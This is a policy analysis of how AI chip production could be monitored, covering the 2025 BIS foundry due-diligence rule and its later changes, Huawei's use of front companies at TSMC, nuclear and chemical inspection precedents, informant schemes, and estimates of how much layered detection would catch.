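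A government could shorten the delay by buying every new Chinese AI chip as soon as it goes on sale and testing a few samples each quarter. A foundry might catch a false order even sooner by comparing new designs with those in its archive. TSMC had made Huawei's AI chips before 2020, and engineers often reuse blocks of circuitry, so a comparison might have flagged Sophgo's design before TSMC made the first wafer. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method, and some customers' contracts may forbid it.

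### The rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule for foundries and packaging firms. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the earlier checks had failed. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But some AI chips have fewer transistors, and a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could also stop a foundry from analysing the design file, and it is hard to calculate a chip's performance from that file.

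Under the new rule, a foundry starts from the assumption that the chip is forbidden. If it wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, it must presume that the chip is an AI processor for data centres, which would need a licence for any destination in the world. The same applies to packaging firms. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer states that the chip's performance is below the controlled level.
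2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging firm confirms the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS gives no separate figure for 2028.)

The controlled performance level depends on a measure called total processing performance:

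total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H100 scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip is controlled if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 in total and at least 5.92 per square millimetre of die.

A foundry can't easily verify a customer's performance figure, but it knows its own process and the size of the die. BIS therefore lets it estimate the number of transistors:

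transistors ≈ maximum transistors per mm² for the process × die area in mm²

The estimate is usually too high, because no chip is packed that densely throughout. If the estimate is over the limit, the foundry can count the transistors in the design file instead. When a package contains several advanced dies, the count includes the transistors in all of them, so BIS wants an answer from the company that packages them.

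BIS initially approved 24 packaging firms and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. A committee of several US agencies reviews new applicants' ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must also agree to let US officials visit them. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't apply.

"Authorised" designer is a temporary status for companies that come from Taiwan or a listed US partner country and that BIS has not yet vetted. Every quarter, the foundry must send BIS the names and quantities of the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it sold to these designers. It must also submit a form with 21 questions about each designer, such as whether the company lacks a website, whether the order is too large for a company of its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. If the answer to any question is yes,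 the foundry must resolve the concern before it goes ahead.

### Sophgo's order under the rule

Suppose Sophgo had placed its order in February 2025, after the rule took effect, and had not been on the Entity List. Its die measured 665.61 mm². TSMC's 7 nm process can fit about 91 million transistors in a square millimetre, so TSMC's first estimate would have been about 61 billion transistors. A count from the design file would probably have been lower. Nvidia's A100, made with the same generation of technology, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm². At that density, Sophgo's die would have about 44 billion.

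Both figures are well over the new limit of 30 billion. But 44 billion is below the old warning level of 50 billion, so TSMC could have followed the 2023 guidance and still accepted the order.

| Check | Result for Sophgo's order |
|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm, so TSMC must presume it is an AI chip |
| Sophgo's own performance figures | Not accepted, because a Chinese designer can't be approved or authorised |
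| Transistor count | Over the limit, whether TSMC or an approved packaging firm counts |
| Entity List | No match |
| The 21 questions | Not required for a Chinese designer; the size of the order might have raised concern |
| Quarterly report | Not required, and it would have come after the first shipments |

TSMC would have needed a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused for a big AI die going to a Chinese company, even if nobody had discovered Huawei's involvement. The rule's best feature is that it doesn't depend on finding out who is behind an order, since a foundry is much better at measuring a die than at investigating a customer.

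Even before the new rule, a false name alone may not have been enough to obtain the later shipments. Published ratings usually put the 910B at 320 trillion operations a second or more at 16 bits, which gives it a score of at least 5,120. Until BIS updated its controls in October 2023, a chip with that score needed a licence for China only if its connections to other chips also exceeded a set speed. Under the updated controls, the score alone was enough to require a licence, so someone presumably understated the performance of the dies that TSMC shipped in 2024, though Sophgo's statements to TSMC aren't public.

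### Ways around the checks

The checks are weaker if the front company has its headquarters somewhere else, such as Taiwan or Japan. It could then qualify as an authorised designer, and its own datasheet would be enough to overcome the presumption, however many transistors the chip had. The foundry would still have to ask who ultimately owned the firm, but the 21 questions might not reveal an owner who hid behind a nominee. BIS would learn the number of chips from the quarterly report, but perhaps not until four months after the first ones had shipped.

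An approved designer could also pass chips to Huawei. CSIS raises this risk and argues that the consequences for TSMC must be "colossal" compared with the profit. The current maximum fine, twice the order's value, doesn't clearly meet that standard. If a foundry keeps about half of the order's value as gross profit, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of paying it is above 25 percent. BIS can also cut off a company's access to American tools and parts, which would be a far bigger threat. It gave Applied Materials a three-year export ban, suspended as long as the company meets its payment and audit obligations.

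An AI chip could fall under the transistor limit and still be powerful enough to be controlled, although BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit is an advanced AI chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a chip that used 30 billion as efficiently would score about 5,900, above the controlled level of 4,800. Such a chip would still legally need a licence, but a foundry that relied only on the transistor count might not realise it.

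Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies at TSMC in September 2025. They say it obtained server processors made on a 5 nm process and probably network switches. If so, TSMC's customer checks were still failing eight months after the rule, although some of these chips may date from before it. The chips aren't AI processors, but getting them from TSMC leaves SMIC more capacity to make AI processors. CSIS thinks the rule will likely keep Chinese AI chip designers from using TSMC, even through complex shell companies. Both views can be right, because the rule is much better at stopping orders for big AI dies than at identifying Huawei behind an order for other chips.

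A monitor could make false names less useful by tracking what happens to the dies after the buyer receives them. Two million Sophgo processors should have appeared in servers, price lists and customers' data centres. If hardly any did, TSMC or BIS had good reason to ask where the dies were long before anyone took apart a Huawei chip. An inspectorate under a treaty could require each buyer to account for the dies it had received.

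### Changes and enforcement since January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the rule within a month, in February 2025, because a licence table in the original text seemed to exempt exactly the chips the rule was about.

A more serious problem arose in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. That separate regulation had introduced the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, which the foundry rule relied on. Tom's Hardware reports that the administration also stopped enforcing the foundry rule, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) states that the rule remains in effect.

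The law firm is probably right. In his letter, Moolenaar complained more narrowly that it had become unclear whether foundries could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Shipments to China still needed licences under older rules, so the uncertainty affected the route that a front company would now want to use. Moolenaar asked BIS either to confirm the worldwide requirement or to write it into another part of the regulations. He also said that foundries had generally kept following the rule.

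Authorised designers originally had to apply for full approval by 13 April 2026. After that date, they would keep their authorised status for only 180 days from applying. A week before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. The delay keeps the datasheet route open to companies that the US government has not vetted.

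The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule that MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes as mainly an attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in overseas data centres. The important part for foundries is that designers located in China and certain other countries, or owned from there, can no longer overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese company could still get a phone processor from TSMC by showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

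Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents the presumption for 16 nm and 14 nm chips as new, but it dates from January 2025. The article also says that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory can no longer be assumed harmless. That claim may come from a drafting error in the 2025 text, where one paragraph applies the presumption to packages "below" 30 billion transistors, although BIS's explanation refers to packages "exceeding" that limit. A cautious foundry could reasonably stop shipping until it knew which BIS meant.

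No one appears to have paid a penalty for breaking the foundry rule itself.

### Cost and lost business

Chipmakers worry more about delay than paperwork. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC held several shipments in November 2026, for both Chinese and other designers, while it reviewed compliance with the new rule. An industry source told the newspaper that the rule would delay shipments to many chip developers worldwide and "hit many emerging startups in many Asian nations". TSMC has not confirmed the holds, and the number and length of the delays are unknown. The delays may be brief, since the rule was only days old.

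Start-ups can reasonably complain that the approved list consists largely of big American companies with long records, which a new firm can't have. A start-up in Singapore doesn't qualify as an authorised designer either, so it has to rely on the transistor count or wait for a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) has a separate part for comments and questions about the foundry checks.

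BIS replies that the countries whose designers can be authorised account for the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue. It also put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few of them can make such chips. BIS expects the rule to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work. That is about 14 minutes per submission, which is implausibly little time to trace a company's ultimate owner. But even at ten hours each, the submissions would take about 17,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly nine full-time employees across the industry. The direct cost would be small compared with a fine of $1 billion.

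The argument about lost Chinese business is less one-sided. Phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo have designed processors for TSMC to make, and the November rule could send those orders to SMIC. TSMC would lose revenue, while SMIC would gain customers and experience that could improve its yield. Patel and colleagues give a reason to accept this outcome, which is that phone chips would take up 7 nm capacity that SMIC could otherwise use for AI processors. But if memory is what limits Huawei's output, losing that capacity would make little difference for now.

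## Insiders, intelligence and inspections on demand

An odd purchase, a satellite photograph or a gap in a fab's records is only grounds for suspicion. To turn that suspicion into a finding, a monitor asks the state for an explanation, visits the site if the explanation is unconvincing, and then has to persuade other governments. Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with this process, which can be very slow.

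In January 2018, Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a building in Tehran. That September, Israel's prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear material at a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019. Iran seemed to have emptied the warehouse by then, but the samples still contained particles of processed uranium, and Iran never explained them to the IAEA's satisfaction. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because of this site. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, 11 abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it.

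The inspectors took about five months to get their samples, and the board took almost seven years to reach its verdict. The small hidden plant described earlier would make about 54,000 H100-equivalents in five months and about 870,000 by the time of the verdict.

One way to speed this up is to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. Baker explains that the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council if it can't verify that the state is complying, without having to prove that the state is building a bomb. In practice, though, it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

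### Who would know about a secret fab

Chipmakers often announce how many people a new fab will employ, which gives a rough idea of how many would have to keep a secret.

| TSMC-led plant, as announced | Wafers a month | Direct jobs | Jobs per 1,000 monthly wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab (2020 plan) | 20,000 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 55,000 | 1,700 | 31 |
| Dresden, Germany | 40,000 | 2,000 | 50 |

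At these ratios, a plant starting 2,000 wafers a month would need only 60 to 160 people. That is surely too few, because the plant would still have to run day and night, with technicians for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and the gas and water systems on every shift. Four shifts of 40 people, plus 150 engineers, would come to 310, and an inexperienced operator would need more. A range of 300 to 600 seems reasonable, not counting the builders, suppliers and drivers, or the staff who package the chips and run the data centre.

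Many of these people wouldn't know that the plant was secret or banned. Under export controls, an engineer at a Chinese fab who told Washington about an unlicensed machine would be helping a foreign government against their own, which is a lot to ask. If China had signed a treaty, the engineer would instead be reporting a breach of China's own promise.

If each of N people has the same small chance r of exposing the secret in a year, the probability that at least one does so within t years is:

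1 − e^(−r × N × t)

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated r from three exposed American secrets, including the National Security Agency's mass surveillance and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year. For 500 people over four years, the lowest rate gives a 0.8 percent chance of a leak and the highest gives 39 percent. Both rates may be too high for a secret fab, because Grimes used only secrets that came out, in a country with a free press. A 90 percent chance of a leak within two years would require about one employee in 430 to come forward each year, more than nine times his highest rate.

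### Paying and protecting informants

A monitor could try to raise that rate by paying informants. Since December 2022, US law has offered informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty in large sanctions cases. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed a similar scheme for export controls, run by BIS. An informant whose evidence led to a $1 billion penalty, the sum Reuters reported as possible for TSMC, could receive $100 million to $300 million.

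Such schemes suit false orders much better than secret fabs. An employee of a foundry or front company can report a business that the US government is able to fine, but a state-owned secret plant will never pay a US fine, so there would be nothing to share with the informant. A fixed reward makes more sense for secret fabs. The US State Department already offers up to $15 million for information that disrupts the finances of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

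*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as simple enough to set up now, with reports that stay private and cover only possible violations. It treats their effectiveness as less certain, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

A state can make speaking out extremely dangerous. China punishes serious espionage with death. According to the New York Times, it killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's informants between 2010 and 2012. A state can also house workers on site, restrict their phones and watch their families. But isolation doesn't always prevent leaks. Two people told Reuters about the EUV prototype within a year of its completion, even though Reuters' sources said that Chinese chip engineers on sensitive projects slept at work and had limited access to phones.

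Inspectors can also ask to interview staff. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, and the inspectors took nobody abroad. Interviews could still expose contradictions, particularly if inspectors chose employees at random and asked about ordinary things such as shift times or the last machine to arrive. Staff would be more likely to reveal secret production at a plant that relied on engineers from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, since those engineers could talk safely once they were home.

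Insiders can reveal what inspectors miss, which is the best argument for relying on them. American inspectors visited Israel's Dimona nuclear site several times in the 1960s without finding its underground plutonium plant, which Israel reportedly hid behind false walls. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs of the plant to the Sunday Times. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A reward scheme has to persuade insiders to come forward despite the risk of such punishment.

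### How secret nuclear sites came to light

The dates of the secret sites that nuclear inspectors missed show how long such places can stay hidden.

| Site | Work began | How outsiders learned of it | Hidden from inspectors for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme | About 1982 | A defector and post-war inspections, in mid-1991 | About 9 years |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | An exile opposition group, in August 2002 | About 2 years |
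| Dair Alzour, Syria | About 2001 | Israeli intelligence; Israel bombed it in September 2007 | At least 6 years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006, with some earlier digging | Western intelligence agencies; Iran admitted it in September 2009 | About 3 years |

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq worked on enrichment in other buildings of the same complex. The programme used calutrons, large magnetic machines that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Foreign analysts were mostly looking for more modern technology. A monitor who searches only for the newest chipmaking machines could likewise miss the hidden plant, which would need only DUV scanners, perhaps bought second-hand.

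In June 1991, inspectors looking for the calutrons photographed trucks carrying them away from a military base, and Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July. The inspectors had far stronger powers than usual because Iraq had just lost a war, so the episode is weak evidence of what ordinary inspections could achieve.

The exile group revealed Natanz before the site held any nuclear material. Under the rules then in force, Iran didn't have to report a new plant until 180 days before material arrived, so the secret construction was not in itself a violation. A chip treaty could close this gap by requiring states to declare a fab when they choose its site.

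Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, was also unfinished when it was revealed. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. US officials said they had known about the site for several years. The intelligence agencies therefore chose not to tell inspectors for some of that time, because they wanted to be sure and had sources to protect.

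A secret fab that took two years to build would just be opening if it were discovered two years after construction began, as Natanz was. If it were discovered after three years, as Fordow was, it would already have made up to a year's worth of chips, or 130,000 H100-equivalents.

Baker cites experts who say the original system didn't look for secret plants because its negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find them and thought few states could build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone. He cautions that the experts offer little evidence for this. If they are right, the precedent is worrying, because proposals for chip treaties also rely on the difficulty of building a supply chain in secret.

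### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which made such visits more routine. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these sites, usually at 24 hours' notice.

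Inspectors can also go almost anywhere else in the country. At a place the state hasn't declared, they may at first take only environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, inspectors can look around and use other instruments. A state that says it can't provide access must try to satisfy the inspectors at a nearby location.

Inspectors still need to know where to use their new powers. Baker argues that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding secret plants. States share these tips voluntarily and inconsistently. Even with the protocol, clearing a country takes a long time. In 2021, 132 states had accepted both the protocol and full safeguards, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material.

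### A right that no one has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused other members, including Russia and Iran, of violating the convention, but has not used this procedure against them. An accuser risks public embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and a guilty state could present the result as proof of innocence. The target might retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's sites. Each year without a request also makes a first request look more hostile.

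China has its own reason to distrust foreign accusations. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in Saudi Arabia found none, and Washington refused to apologise.

A chip treaty could make inspections seem less hostile by requiring a few each year, with some sites chosen at random from a list of plausible buildings. A visit would then not necessarily imply an accusation. A government with a tip could add the site to the list without saying why, and the host might guess the reason but couldn't be sure.

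The convention's timetable would suit a search for fabs fairly well. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and may then delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours, so it could have five days to prepare. That isn't long enough to remove a cleanroom, its gas pipes and machines weighing many tonnes. Inspectors could probably tell within an hour of entering whether a supposed warehouse was a fab.

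Five days would be long enough to hide what a known fab was making. The small plant would have about 6,000 wafers in process, in 240 standard carriers that would fit in one or two trucks. Under the convention, the host has up to 12 hours after the team arrives in the country to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and by then the wafers could be gone. Inspectors should therefore treat an empty production line as suspicious, since no commercial operator would clear one out just before a visit.

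### BIS checks in China

American export-control officers have much weaker rights to visit Chinese factories. BIS runs end-use checks to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China, the Ministry of Commerce must approve each visit and sends officials along.

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Additional Protocol visit | BIS end-use check in China |
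|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | Any member state | The IAEA | BIS |
| Where it can go | Anywhere in a member state | Reported sites; elsewhere, sampling first | A party to a particular export |
| Can the host refuse? | No, but it can restrict access to sensitive areas | Only by offering an alternative | Yes |
| Notice | At least 12 hours, then up to 108 hours before entry | Usually 24 hours | As long as Chinese officials take to agree a date |
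| Use so far | None known | Regular | Dozens in a typical year |

BIS reported more than 1,500 checks worldwide in its 2023 financial year, then a record. At the time it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, usually with only one or two in mainland China. Even if Beijing agreed to every request, such a small staff could not keep track of thousands of chipmaking machines.

BIS can't compel a visit, but it can penalise companies whose government blocks one. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS puts a company on the Unverified List, which restricts its access to American goods, if its government hasn't allowed a check within 60 days. If another 60 days pass without one, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. China then began to allow more checks, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. This is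 good evidence that pressure can secure checks, at least on companies that want American goods.

End-use checks wouldn't help much with a secret fab. The threat of being put on the Entity List has no effect on a plant that is already on it or buys nothing from America, and a company with four months' warning can move a machine. Each check also covers only a particular export, so an officer who comes to see an etching tool has no right to search the next building or take a wafer away for measurement.

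### Persuading others without exposing the source

Tips vary a great deal in quality, and a monitor needs some way to weigh them. Suppose satellite analysts have a list of 100 buildings that could be fabs, and one of them really is. The odds that any particular building is the fab are 1 to 99. A tip changes those odds as follows:

odds after the tip = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the tip would be if the building were the fab than if it weren't. A ratio of 50 raises the probability that the building is the fab from 1 percent to 34 percent. A second, independent tip with a ratio of 20 raises it to 91 percent, which is ample reason to ask for an inspection. But if both tips come from the same person, the second adds almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays at about 34 percent.

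Other governments can't judge whether two tips are independent unless they know something about the sources. But that information could get an informant killed or reveal to the suspect which phone is being monitored, so agencies tend to share their conclusions and withhold the evidence.

The United States did lasting damage when it publicly presented evidence against Iraq that turned out to be wrong. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the UN Security Council to argue that Iraq had banned weapons. His claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A month later, the IAEA told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

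The IAEA has had more success when it used intelligence only to decide where to look. In February 1993, its board was shown American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. The photographs were persuasive largely because the IAEA's own samples had already shown that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. A chip inspectorate could likewise accept tips from anyone in private but base its findings only on what its own staff saw, counted or measured, so a tip would need to be right only about the location.

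Export controls require less evidence. To put a company on the Entity List, US officials need reasonable cause to believe that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests, and a majority of the agencies on a committee must agree. They don't have to publish the intelligence or convince China. The list is therefore useful for acting on incomplete evidence, though officials were slow to list several of the fabs linked to Huawei. Allies may hesitate to follow a decision if they can't see the evidence for it, which matters when the chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

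### The fear of spying

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspectors had left the country the previous month, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq didn't let them return until November 2002.

Inspections at a fab would raise commercial as well as military concerns about secrecy. Chipmakers already guard their yield data, but an experienced engineer could also learn a lot from the order of the machines or the settings on a screen. According to Baker, Japan had similar worries about its nuclear industry and pressed for especially strict secrecy rules for IAEA inspectors. He also cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of an inspector disclosing safeguards information, though the agency was reporting on itself.

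Arms control treaties deal with this mostly through practical precautions. The host escorts inspectors and examines their equipment, and on visits to American and Russian missiles it could cover the warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. A fab could switch off its screens and cover its control panels without hiding the number of scanners. For short-notice visits, the inspectorate could send people from countries without a competing chip industry, although few of those countries have people with the right skills.

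Reciprocity might reassure hosts too. Baker reports that countries without nuclear weapons feared inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and that the nuclear powers eased this fear by accepting inspections of their own civilian plants. For chips, Intel's fabs in Arizona would have to be as open to inspectors as SMIC's in Shanghai. American companies might find that harder to accept than verification in principle.

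### Calls for unilateral monitoring

IFP wants US intelligence agencies to learn, without waiting for an agreement, where foreign competitors have large amounts of AI computing power and what they use it for. It suggests combining human informants, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. This would follow the way US agencies already track nuclear material and support the IAEA's investigations.

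IFP gives two reasons. Technology that checks how declared data centres use their chips is of little use if the other side could have large undeclared ones. Governments might also want an agreement before that technology is ready, and would then have to rely on intelligence to judge compliance. This second situation seems quite likely, because by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI.

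The proposal is mainly about data centres and mentions chip production only as part of the supply chain, but the same informants and intercepts could reveal a secret fab. An agency that knew how many chips a country was using could also compare the total with known production and imports. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the main drawbacks of national intelligence are that it is more adversarial than the other methods and hard for third parties to check. An American assessment that China had no secret fabs might satisfy Washington, but it would not reassure Beijing about secret American fabs, so China would need comparable capabilities of its own or a neutral inspectorate.

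Allies could also pool intelligence. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that includes a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The signatories include Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

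### Verification in the US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). IFP recommended that the two countries use it to start discussing which verification technologies they might use, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party.

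There is no public sign that they have done so. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed his aims for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that these were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The list did not include verification or chip production. VOA reported in mid-November that the warning channel, which officials had discussed in September, was not yet working.

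After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips because it concerns decisions made inside military headquarters.

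Researchers have gone further than the governments. Later that month, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discussed ways to turn broad AI commitments into specific claims that each country could check. The group, which includes Chinese and Western scholars, says practical arrangements still need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

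A private channel for raising concerns about chip production could be useful even before the United States and China agree on inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could privately question the other about possible treaty violations. If Washington and Beijing had a similar forum, either could ask about a suspicious building without making a public accusation, and the other could offer documents or a visit without appearing to give in.

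## How much the methods would catch together

To hide a fab, a state would have to keep it out of suppliers' records, make it look ordinary from above and stop several hundred employees from talking. The methods should therefore catch more together than any one would alone. How much more depends mainly on whether they can all fail for the same reason.

### The argument from layers

An AI chip at an unreported location was either made secretly or moved from a reported location. Baker lists at least two layers of detection for each route, at least two more for finding chips in storage or use, and one for human sources. That makes at least five layers for either route.

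Suppose three layers each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret plant. Suppose also that they are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the others more likely. The chance that all three miss the plant is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Three mediocre methods would then catch 87.5 percent of such plants, and five would catch 97 percent. Baker thinks some of his layers are much better than mediocre. He estimates that instruments on chipmaking machines could detect at least 90 percent of attempts to under-report output, and he gives the same figure for his combined methods of finding unreported machines. These figures are his judgement, supported by the good record of similar methods in nuclear arms control. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these methods would work at a fab.

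Fewer than five layers apply to production, because Baker's total also covers storage and use. Against a secret fab he lists satellites and other national means, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections. But inspectors need a reason to visit a site, so they would never go to a fab that the satellites and sales records had both missed. If satellites and sales records each catch half of secret fabs, and inspectors recognise 90 percent of the fabs they visit, the system catches:

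(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 67.5%

Counting inspections as a separate layer would wrongly give 97.5 percent.

The number of layers also depends on how the state cheats. Of Baker's measures, only monitoring the exits could catch a falsely reported yield, though counting the failed dies would add a second layer. A state that knows the system will look for the trick that the fewest layers could catch, so an average over all tricks would be too optimistic.

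Governments also have to decide how many layers must raise an alarm before they act. In the three-layer example, they would catch 87.5 percent of secret plants if they acted on any alarm, but only 50 percent if they waited for two layers to agree, which is no better than having one layer. But if each layer wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest fabs a year, a monitor that watched 80 fabs and acted on any alarm would needlessly investigate about 11 of them every year. Waiting for two layers to agree would cut this to less than one.

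### When several layers fail at once

Independence is the most doubtful part of the argument. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a single cause defeats all three layers. Suppose also that each layer still catches half of all secret plants overall, which means that it misses 37.5 percent of them when the common cause is absent. The chance that all three miss is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ ≈ 24%

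This is nearly twice the figure for independent layers.

| Chance that one cause defeats every layer | Missed with three layers | Missed with five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 24% | 21% |
| 30% | 32% | 30% |

If a single cause can make every layer of detection fail at once, adding layers can't lower the miss rate below the chance of that cause occurring. A monitor with a 20 percent risk of such a failure would do better to reduce that risk than to add two more layers.

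If a state bribed or blackmailed the officials who run inspections, the machine inventories, die counts, exit checks and staff interviews could all fail together. Satellite images and foreign suppliers' records would still work, as long as someone outside the inspectorate checked them. Governments therefore have a good reason to gather their own intelligence on chip production, even if they trust the inspectors.

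A wholly domestic supply chain could weaken detection more, because it would undermine several methods at once. If China made its own machines, materials and memory, the monitor would lose the sales records, service visits and memory counts that foreign companies can provide. A secret fab would also be harder to identify by satellite among dozens of similar buildings. Human sources would be harder to find, because the fab could hire plenty of local engineers, who are less likely to talk than foreigners who go home.

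*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar argument for layered verification, but of how data centres use their chips. It proposes six "largely independent" layers and claims that each could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to the chips, and the paper says states could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) need less preparation, but the paper calls their effectiveness unclear. The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews rather than trials, and has not been peer-reviewed.

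Detection methods are more likely to be independent when they cover different stages of a chip's life. For example, having domestic chipmaking machines wouldn't help a state hide the 130 megawatts it would need to run a year's output from the small hidden plant described earlier. A monitor that missed the fab could still find the chips, though possibly only after they had been used to train a prohibited model.

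### The published estimates

Few people have tried to put a number on what a whole system would miss.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | At least 90 percent detection for some layers | Each attempted violation | Personal judgement, with nuclear precedents |
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents escape monitoring | All unmonitored chips under its proposed treaty | One researcher's guess |
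| AI Futures Project | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power | A Chinese effort that starts a year before a deal | A model that relies on the team's assumptions |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled | Finished chips that reached China through 2025 | Alleged cases and market evidence, corrected for what went undetected |

The MIRI researcher introduces the range with "Nobody knows" and doesn't explain how they estimated it. Because the researcher expects inspectors to find nearly all new chips, the range seems to allow for almost no secret production. The small hidden plant alone could produce enough to reach the top of the range in about four years.

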